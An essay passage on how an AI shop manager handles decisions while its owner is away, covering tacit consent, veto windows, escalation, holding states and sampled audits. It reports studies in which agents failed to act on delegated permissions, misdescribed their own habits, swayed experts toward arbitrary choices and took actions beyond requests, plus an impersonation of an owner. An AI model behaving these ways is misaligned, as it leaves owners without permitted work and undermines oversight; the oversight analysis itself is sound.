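Philosophers have worked out more general conditions for *tacit consent*, which a person gives by not objecting. A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who moves a board meeting to Tuesday and asks whether there are any objections. The board members consent by saying nothing. According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, their silence counts as consent only if they know they are being asked for it. T. R. Edward also lists a reasonable period for objecting and a reasonably easy way to do it. An owner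 who hasn't opened the message does not meet the first condition, and an owner on a long flight may have no easy way to object.

The chance that the owner has read the message also affects what the manager can infer from silence. Suppose the owner would approve 80 percent of plans of a certain kind, always objects after reading a bad one, and never replies to a good one.

| Chance that the owner has read the message | Chance that the owner approves, if there is no reply |
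|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% |

The owner's silence is weak evidence that a plan is good if the manager isn't sure the owner has read it. If there is a 50 percent chance that the owner has read the plan, silence raises the manager's confidence in it to 89 percent, just short of the 90 percent threshold for a £50 refund. That figure assumes the owner objects to every bad plan they read. If they object to only half, the manager's confidence falls to 84 percent.

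Permission has to come from a rule the owner accepted earlier, however strong the manager's inference about what the owner would want. Such a rule usually sets a *veto window*, in which the manager announces an action and carries it out at a stated time unless the owner stops it. For example, the owner might agree that on working days the manager can pause advertising for a sold-out product four hours after announcing it. This is reasonable because an owner who notices late can switch the advertising back on and lose only a few clicks. The window should run only while the owner is reachable, perhaps starting when the owner has answered something else that day. An owner would probably sleep through a four-hour window that opened at 02:00.

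The manager needs an explicit yes before deleting the customer records. No veto window is suitable, because an objection that arrives an hour late can't bring them back. Computer security has long called this principle *fail-safe defaults*. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies it to agents by stopping an action unless every relevant control positively clears it, so a missing answer has the same effect as a refusal.

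The supplier can't normally turn silence into a contract either. Article 18 of the United Nations convention on international sales, which UNCITRAL reproduces in its digest of court decisions, provides that silence or inactivity "does not in itself amount to acceptance". But Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of international commercial law, lists exceptions. Silence can bind a business that has begun to perform the contract, or one whose long relationship or established practice with the other side requires it to reject an offer it doesn't want. If the shop's last three contracts with this supplier renewed automatically because nobody objected, the manager should write to the supplier before Sunday's deadline that there is no agreement without the owner's signature. National law may differ, so an owner with contracts like this should check it before leaving.

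### What to do while waiting

An unanswered question should hold up only the work that depends on it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a way to build this into the software that agents use. When an action needs approval, the software saves the whole request, sends it to the person who can approve it, and gives the agent a reference number and an estimated wait time. The agent can then work on other tasks, and the software notifies it when the answer arrives. If the person approves, the action resumes from the saved request, so its details can't change in the meantime.

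That protects the owner from approving one thing and getting another, but not from changes in the shop. Suppose the manager asks on Friday to order 200 boxes from a new supplier, and on Sunday a worker finds 150 in a storeroom. If the owner approves the saved request on Monday, the order will go through exactly as written and the shop will have too many boxes. The manager should check that the reasons for an old request still hold before acting on the approval, and ask again if they don't.

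There is a further problem if the manager goes quiet as well. An owner who hears nothing all weekend can't tell whether the shop is running smoothly or the manager crashed on Friday night. The following procedure deals with both kinds of silence:

1. Continue all the work that doesn't depend on the answer.
2. Send reports at fixed times, even when nothing has changed.
3. In each report, list what is blocked, which answer it needs and when the deadline is.
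4. Remind the owner while there is still time to act on a reply.
5. Try a second channel, and then a deputy the owner has named.
6. At the stated time, carry out the fallback. If there is none, enter a safe holding state.

The second step looks wasteful, since it produces messages with no news in them. But when the owner knows that a report is due at 09:00 and 18:00, a missing one is a warning. A separate program should watch for missing reports and alert the owner, because a manager that has crashed can't announce it. To avoid adding to the owner's interruptions, routine reports can arrive without a sound. Saturday evening's might read:

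> As of Saturday, 18:00, all 31 of today's parcels have left, and I have provisionally paid one refund (£50). **The supplier contract is blocked until you choose a product line, and I need your choice by Sunday, 11:00.** If I don't hear from you by then, I will buy a £200 extension and will not sign. Nothing else needs your attention before Monday. I will send the next report on Sunday at 09:00.

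An owner who glances at this for ten seconds learns that the manager is working, what it is waiting for and what it will do next.

Developers already have tools for reminders and long waits. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for agent developers, describes approvals that can stay open for months without keeping the agent running. In its expense-claim example, the software sends a reminder after four hours and passes the claim to a manager after 24. Another example sets a seven-day limit, after which the software reports an error and the claim does not go through. For the supplier contract, the intervals have to fit the deadline.

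| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Friday, 19:00 | Send the question on the owner's usual channel |
| Saturday, 10:00 | Send a reminder in the same conversation |
| Saturday, 19:00 | Send a text message |
| Sunday, 09:00 | Contact the deputy |
| Sunday, 11:00 | Buy the extension if the mandate allows it |
| Monday, 09:00 | Put the question first on the owner's list |

The reminder should repeat the original question word for word. If the manager rewrites it and the owner replies "yes", the manager won't know which version the owner is answering. The owner should also set up the second channel in advance. A reply from an unfamiliar number could come from anyone, and the researchers who impersonated Ash's owner succeeded by starting a conversation in a new channel.

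### What a deputy can decide

The owner needs to appoint the deputy. Otherwise, a manager that gets no reply might turn to whoever answers fastest, perhaps a warehouse employee, who has no more right than the manager to commit the shop to £24,000. The mandate should give the deputy's name and verified contact details, the decisions they may make, any spending limit, and the point at which they take over. It also helps if the owner checks that the deputy will be reachable when the owner is not.

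A deputy with the authority to decide may still lack the information needed to decide well. Suppose the deputy is the owner's business partner, who can sign contracts and is 90 percent sure which product line will stay. Signing would then be worth £300 on average (0.9 × £3,000 − 0.1 × £24,000). If the owner hasn't replied by Sunday noon, buying the extension is worth £2,500, because there is a 90 percent chance of a reply before Monday evening. Signing would be the better choice only if the partner were more than 98 percent sure.

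The partner may therefore help most by approving the £200. The partner can do that without knowing the owner's plans, and it gives the manager the authority it lacks if the owner forgot to allow for an extension. When the manager contacts a deputy, it should offer this kind of limited decision along with the main one, because a deputy who sees only "sign or decline" may feel obliged to settle the matter.

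### A safe holding state

If neither the owner nor the deputy answers, and the manager has no fallback for what comes up next, it needs a *safe holding state*, a reduced way of working that it can keep up for some time without making new commitments or losing anything it can't restore. Switching everything off wouldn't be safe for the shop, because customers have paid for parcels that are still in the warehouse.

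Friday's mandate expires at 09:00 on Monday, when the owner is due back. If the owner is ill or stuck at an airport, the manager will then have no authority even to answer a customer. The owner can prevent this by adding a second, narrower mandate that takes effect at 09:00 if nobody has replied.

| Matter | In the holding state |
|---|---|
| Paid orders | Send them with the usual delivery firms |
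| Product pages | Correct errors and mark goods as sold out, but make no other changes |
| Refunds within the policy | Pay them |
| Refunds outside the policy | Hold them, and tell customers that a decision will take longer |
| Supplier contracts | Sign nothing, and tell suppliers that the owner is delayed |
| Customer records | Keep them and make a fresh backup |
| Provisional answers | Make no new ones |

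Provisional refunds stop because the owner accepted up to £150 of possible losses for one weekend, not for an absence of unknown length. Tallam's architecture has a similar range of responses between permission and refusal, including pausing an action, limiting what an agent may do and rolling back something it has done. The holding state mostly limits what an agent may do.

The manager must separately decide what to do with work that already depends on a provisional answer. Suppose it has provisionally chosen Firm A for Tuesday's parcels, and nobody reviews that choice before Firm B stops taking bookings. The manager should keep Firm A so that the parcels still have a van. It should then record in the ledger that the answer took effect without a review, not that the owner confirmed it.

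A holding state doesn't stay safe forever. Customers whose refunds are on hold will lose patience, and the shop will keep selling goods that nobody is authorised to reorder. The second mandate should therefore have a time limit too. After a week, for instance, the manager could stop accepting new orders, finish sending the old ones and put a notice on the website.

### Agents whose users are asleep

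Most tests of agents have a simulated user who always answers. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, a test in which the user is sometimes away. It has ten scenarios, each lasting 7 to 10 simulated days, in settings such as research, travel and shopping. The agent handles requests and looks for useful work that nobody has asked for. While the user is asleep or unavailable, messages don't get through and requests for approval receive no decision. The lack of a decision never counts as permission.

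Each scenario contains a moment when two tasks compete and one of them can wait. In one, a user called Jordan has 20 minutes on the phone. Reviewing a monitor purchase would take 10 minutes, and discussing the monitor's warranty would take all 20. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty at any time in the next 30 days. The agent should deal with the purchase and say explicitly that it will come back to the warranty later, because leaving the warranty out without mentioning it doesn't count.

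Oh and colleagues ran nine models in up to three agent frameworks each, 23 combinations in all, with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

| Model and framework | Put the urgent task first | Explicitly postponed the other | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 84% | 65% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73% | 44% | 41% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 74% | 27% | 26% |
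| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 61% | 22% | 19% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Codex | 52% | 10% | 10% |

Across all 23 combinations, agents put the urgent task first 44 percent of the time but explicitly postponed the other task in 11 percent of cases. In some of the failures, then, the agent worked on the right task but didn't tell the user that the other one was still waiting. Requiring agents to list blocked and postponed work might fix part of this, though Oh and colleagues didn't test it. The framework also mattered a good deal, since Opus 5 did both things right about 1.5 times as often in OpenClaw as in Claude Code. More reasoning helped GPT 5.6 Sol only a little in Codex, raising its score from 10 to 17 percent at the highest setting.

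The agents also held back when they had permission to act. When the user had delegated an action outright, they made no valid attempt at it in 77 percent of cases, and even Opus 5 made none in 46 percent. Asking for permission the manager already has might mean just one needless question if the owner is at the keyboard, but it can stop the work until morning if the owner is asleep. The scores cover whole runs, so they don't show whether agents did worse while the user was away.

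Oh and colleagues also asked 30 students and professionals to judge written scenarios. Participants accepted correct but unrequested help only 27 percent of the time when it competed with what they were doing. They accepted unrequested work 98 percent of the time if the agent did it while they slept, even though the result needed correcting the next day. This is encouraging for an AI manager that prepares drafts over the weekend.

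They were much less forgiving about permission. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting a user's wishes about approval, but rose by only 1.27 when an agent went back to respecting them. In one sequence, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43 after a single lapse and a return to good behaviour. The agents' work was correct throughout. One participant saw no major harm in the outcome but wrote that "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested". The participants, most of them students, were reading about an agent rather than using one. Still, if a manager signs a contract because its owner is asleep, the owner may trust it with less afterwards, even if the contract is good.

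## Checking the decisions and changing the limits

When the owner returns, the manager's questions are on the owner's phone and the provisional answers are in the ledger. But the owner won't learn of the decisions the manager made alone unless somebody looks for them, so the owner needs a way to check those decisions, and some rules for changing the mandate afterwards.

### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example from the shop |
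|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Decisions the manager should have asked about, as a share of those it took alone | An £80 refund outside the policy |
| Needless escalations | Questions the owner didn't need to see, as a share of all questions | Which font to use |
| Reversals | Provisional answers the owner rejects, as a share of those reviewed | Firm B in place of Firm A |
| Hours blocked | Hours by which each unanswered question delays other work, added up | 63 hours for product wording held all weekend |
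| Time to review | Hours from a provisional answer to the owner's decision on it | 24 hours for Tuesday's parcels |

The reviewer should judge whether the manager ought to have asked its owner based on what it knew at the time, not on how the decision turned out. The £80 refund should have been escalated because it exceeded the £60 limit, even if the customer deserved it. A manager that is correctly 95 percent sure about each £50 refund will still get about one in 20 wrong, and the escalation threshold allows for those errors.

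The share of reversals understates how often the owner disagrees, since the owner may keep a bad choice to avoid undoing it. The review should record separately whether the owner agrees with the choice and whether to undo the work. The protocol by Shahid and colleagues also records whether a correction replaces the agent's decision or only improves how the agent expressed it. Only replacing the decision suggests poor judgement.

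How quickly a decision is reviewed matters mainly relative to the last chance to undo it. For Tuesday's parcels, that chance came 26 hours after the provisional answer.

### Why missed escalations stay hidden

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) shows that an agent can look better than it is to someone who sees only its escalations. The agent in the study investigated 60 cases, and a rule sent two of them to a person. Both escalations were justified, because the agent was wrong about both cases. But the agent was also wrong about 19 of the other 58, and the rule missed all 19, even though the researchers wrote the rule after seeing where the agent failed.

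The owner can't rely on the manager's own description of how it behaves. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' descriptions of their own habits with what they did on everyday tasks. The comparison covered 23 points, including when the models ask the user questions, and the descriptions matched the models' most common behaviour on only about half of them.

The manager's own list of decisions may also be incomplete. In *RSI-Prime* (2026), reviewers checked 400 records of decisions and accepted 98.75 percent of them as genuine decisions supported by the source. *RSI-Prime* notes that such an audit can't estimate how many decisions went unrecorded. The shop's owner, not the manager, should therefore choose the sample and draw it from payments, sent messages and file histories.

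### A weekly sample for the shop

Suppose the manager makes 400 decisions alone in an ordinary week. The owner groups them by risk and reviews a random sample from each group.

| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Missed escalations found | Each stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk: product wording, routine replies | 300 | 15 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Medium risk: delivery bookings, refunds within the policy | 80 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
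| High risk: refunds outside the policy, promises to suppliers | 20 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 400 | 55 | 6 | – | 31 |

The estimated rate is 31 in 400, or about 8 percent. Dividing 6 by 55 would give 11 percent, which is too high because the sample deliberately includes a larger share of risky decisions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that this kind of estimate is valid even if the decisions are sorted badly into groups, because the selection within each group is random and each group is weighted by its size.

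If the owner spread the 55 reviews evenly over all 400 decisions, the reviews would cover fewer than three of the 20 high-risk ones on average and would probably miss all three serious mistakes. In a test on hiring software, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that reviewing the riskiest 5 percent of decisions identified 55 percent of the candidates harmed by bias, compared with 6 percent for a random selection. But an owner who reviewed only the riskiest decisions would miss any dangerous ones wrongly sorted as low-risk, so the low-risk group needs a few checks too.

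One week's figures for the low-risk group are very rough. The 20 missed escalations are an estimate based on finding only one, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 94. The owner should combine several weeks before drawing conclusions. The three missed escalations in the high-risk group are an exact count, provided the owner judged them correctly.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a rule that adjusts the amount of checking as errors turn up. A person checks every decision in which the AI's confidence is below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the rest. The rule aims to let a chosen fraction α of the AI's errors escape checking. After each error that a check finds, the threshold moves by

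η × (1 − π − α) ÷ π

where π was the probability of checking that decision and η sets the size of the steps. Suppose γ is 5 percent and α is 20 percent. An error below the threshold, where π is 1, lowers the threshold by 0.2η. An error found in a random check raises it by 15η, because it stands for about 19 others that nobody saw. One such discovery therefore outweighs 75 errors of the other kind.

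The method works even if the AI's confidence is inaccurate. After n errors, the expected share that escapes is within (1/η + 1/γ)/n of the target. If η is 0.05 and the threshold moves after every decision, coming within 5 percentage points takes 800 errors, or about six months at 31 errors a week. If the owner instead reviews one batch of 400 decisions a week, the term 1/γ becomes 400/γ, and reaching the same margin takes about a century. The shop can use the random checks and the weighting, but the guarantee is only practical for much busier systems.

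Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor is always right, but a reviewer who reads the agent's reasoning first may be wrong. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favoured randomly assigned options, and they chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60 percent of cases when the agent argued against it, but in 6 percent when the agent agreed. The owner should therefore write down a verdict before seeing the manager's reasons, as in a test of the proxy.

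### How people's oversight changes with experience

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic examined its own records to see how people supervise agents. Most of the results concern Claude Code, where a "turn" runs from the user's message until Claude stops.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% among users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Claude Code users who joined after 19 September 2025 |
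| Turns the user interrupts | About 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% among experienced users | The same users |
| How often Claude stops to ask for clarification | More than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest | 500,000 Claude Code sessions |
| Irreversible actions | 0.8% | 998,481 actions by agents that other companies built on Claude |

Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Another 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11 percent were to get approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct something.

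Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the study didn't test whether users interrupted the right turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run uninterrupted. People can also learn bad shortcuts with experience. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

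The rise in automatic approval doesn't prove that individual users came to trust Claude more. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was a very heavy user and may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some of the rise may just come from people changing that setting. The figures date from before auto mode became the default.

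Claude itself labelled the actions as reversible or irreversible, and it often couldn't tell real work from a test. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. Because Claude judged each action separately, the 0.8 percent doesn't measure how often a series of reversible steps added up to something nobody could undo. At that rate, the shop's manager would still take about three irreversible actions a week, and a random sample of 15 decisions would have an 89 percent chance of missing all of them.

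The study counted how often Claude asked, but not how often it should have asked. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so an owner still needs to check a sample of the AI manager's decisions for any it should have escalated.

### Rules for widening and narrowing a mandate

1. Change the limits for one type of decision at a time, using evidence from that type.
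2. Let the manager suggest more authority, but only the owner grant it.
3. Reduce authority automatically when errors rise.
4. Set a ceiling that no record of success can raise.
5. Start a new record when the model, the tools or the business changes.

The first three rules resemble those that *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes for professional work. Its agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. To move up a level, the agent needs a low rate of human corrections, a lower rate than three review periods earlier, and a person's recorded approval. It moves down without anyone's approval if corrections become too frequent. Taken literally, the second condition would hold back an agent that never needed correcting, because its rate couldn't fall below zero. The shop could instead require only that the rate hasn't risen. Weber and Taneja, who work for a company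 developing such a system, ran a small pilot that measured the quality of an agent's answers but didn't test the rules for moving up.

Corrections may also be rare because the reviewer has stopped checking. The owner should therefore widen a limit only if the weekly sample supports it, because that sample doesn't depend on the manager having asked. The owner can also test a new threshold on old decisions. *READY or Not* (2026) describes how to save an agent's completed work and calculate how different rules for human review would have handled it. An agent's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much it can do unsupervised. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in the *READY or Not* research, two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 percent of cases to reach the same reliability.

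In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the owner sets a ceiling on the agent's authority under a grant, and a good record can only earn the agent more authority up to that ceiling. Without the ceiling, the agent could help produce the evidence that justifies expanding its own authority. For instance, the shop's owner might start with refunds of up to £60, allow up to £100 after good results, and require a new mandate for anything larger.

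Zhang and Zhang also have the owner list which changes a grant survives. If anything else changes, the grant is suspended until the owner looks at it again, even if the next action is small. The shop's list might look like this:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces the manager's model | Return to the starting limits and begin a new record |
| The manager gains access to the bank account | Suspend its authority over payments until the owner sets new limits |
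| A new worker agent takes over refunds | Give it a small share of the limit and review all its decisions at first |
| The shop begins selling to trade customers | Keep the old limits for existing customers and start a separate record for the new ones |
| The manager corrects a spelling mistake in its notes | Carry on |

It makes sense to start a new record after a change of model, even if the new model is better. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that the choice of how much autonomy to give an agent is separate from how capable it is. New models can also behave differently in ways that matter for a mandate. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on a study of about 7,500 runs in which changing the model inside the same coding tool altered the rate of actions beyond the request by up to 15.9 percentage points.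 Removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate from 0 to 17.1 percent, so a change to the manager's instructions may call for a new record too.

### Small decisions and rare large ones

An owner who extends trust gradually learns from mistakes the shop can recover from, and doesn't have to predict on the first day how good the manager will be. Some of what the owner learns, such as whether the manager reports its own errors and respects limits it could have evaded, also applies to other types of decisions.

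The objection is that 500 good refunds are weak evidence that the manager would handle a £24,000 contract well. The contract depends on different facts, such as which product line the shop will keep, and the other party has more reason to mislead the manager. An agent with bad values might also behave well until the stakes were high enough. And the savings from small decisions may not cover one large mistake. If the shop saves £4 each time the manager pays a refund without asking, it needs 6,000 such refunds to recover £24,000.

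The objection applies more strongly to good records than to bad ones. If a manager repeatedly exceeds a £60 refund limit, the owner has a reason to keep it away from contracts. Always respecting the limit removes that reason, but doesn't give the owner a reason to trust the manager with contracts. Gradual trust therefore works well for raising a refund limit from £60 to £80, where the owner can review every refund in the new range for the first month, but it can't justify moving from refunds to contracts.

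The manager can build a track record on contracts without any authority over them. Before the owner decides, the manager writes down what it would do, and the owner later compares this with the actual decision. A small shop signs too few contracts for this record to justify letting the manager sign, but it may show that the manager's drafts are good enough for the owner to spend less time on them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar division between routine, reversible tasks, which get standing permissions, and high-stakes tasks, whose permissions adapt to the risk.

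### Whether a checkpoint changes the outcome

The weekly sample can also show whether the owner's approvals do any good. In the Business Times opinion piece *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that banks should find out where human review catches material problems or changes what an agent does, and where it only adds delay. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

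Suppose the shop's owner approves 100 replies to complaints and changes none. The manager may be excellent, or the owner may not be reading the replies. Ghanem suggests comparing the rate of changes with a separate measure of the manager's errors. If 5 percent of such replies in the weekly sample are wrong, an attentive owner would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding nothing to change in 100. If only 0.5 percent are wrong, finding nothing is the most likely result, and the owner has spent £500, at £5 an approval, checking replies that were nearly all fine. In that case, the owner could remove the checkpoint and rely on the sample.

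Another test is to plant mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers some proposals that are materially wrong, with the software set to block them whatever the reviewer decides. If the reviewer approves them, the agent in practice has more autonomy than its official settings allow. The shop's owner could ask a business partner to add a few such replies each month.

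Frequent changes don't prove that a checkpoint works either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out. The owner may be replacing good answers with bad ones, so someone should check a few of the changes too. The results can also depend on why a person stepped in. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) found that people could make up for the AI's technical limits when it passed them a customer's problem, although this took longer. But when the software called in a person because the customer was frustrated, ratings fell more than in chats the AI handled alone. Those customers were already unhappy, so the person may not have caused the fall.

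The main reply to Pan's argument is that some checkpoints serve purposes other than catching errors. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may be needed for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several such roles for a person, including protecting the dignity of those affected, justifying decisions and slowing a process down. An employee facing dismissal may reasonably want a person to hear their side and answer for the decision, even if software would have reached the same one.

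But accountability can become an excuse for keeping a checkpoint that does nothing. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that the person at such a checkpoint may become a scapegoat for failures they couldn't control. A fair test is whether the person has the information, time and power to refuse, and can explain the decision afterwards. The owner's signature on the supplier contract passes this test if they have read the terms, even if they sign every draft the manager prepares. A deputy with two minutes to approve 50 dismissals doesn't have enough time, so their approval fails the test even if every dismissal was justified.
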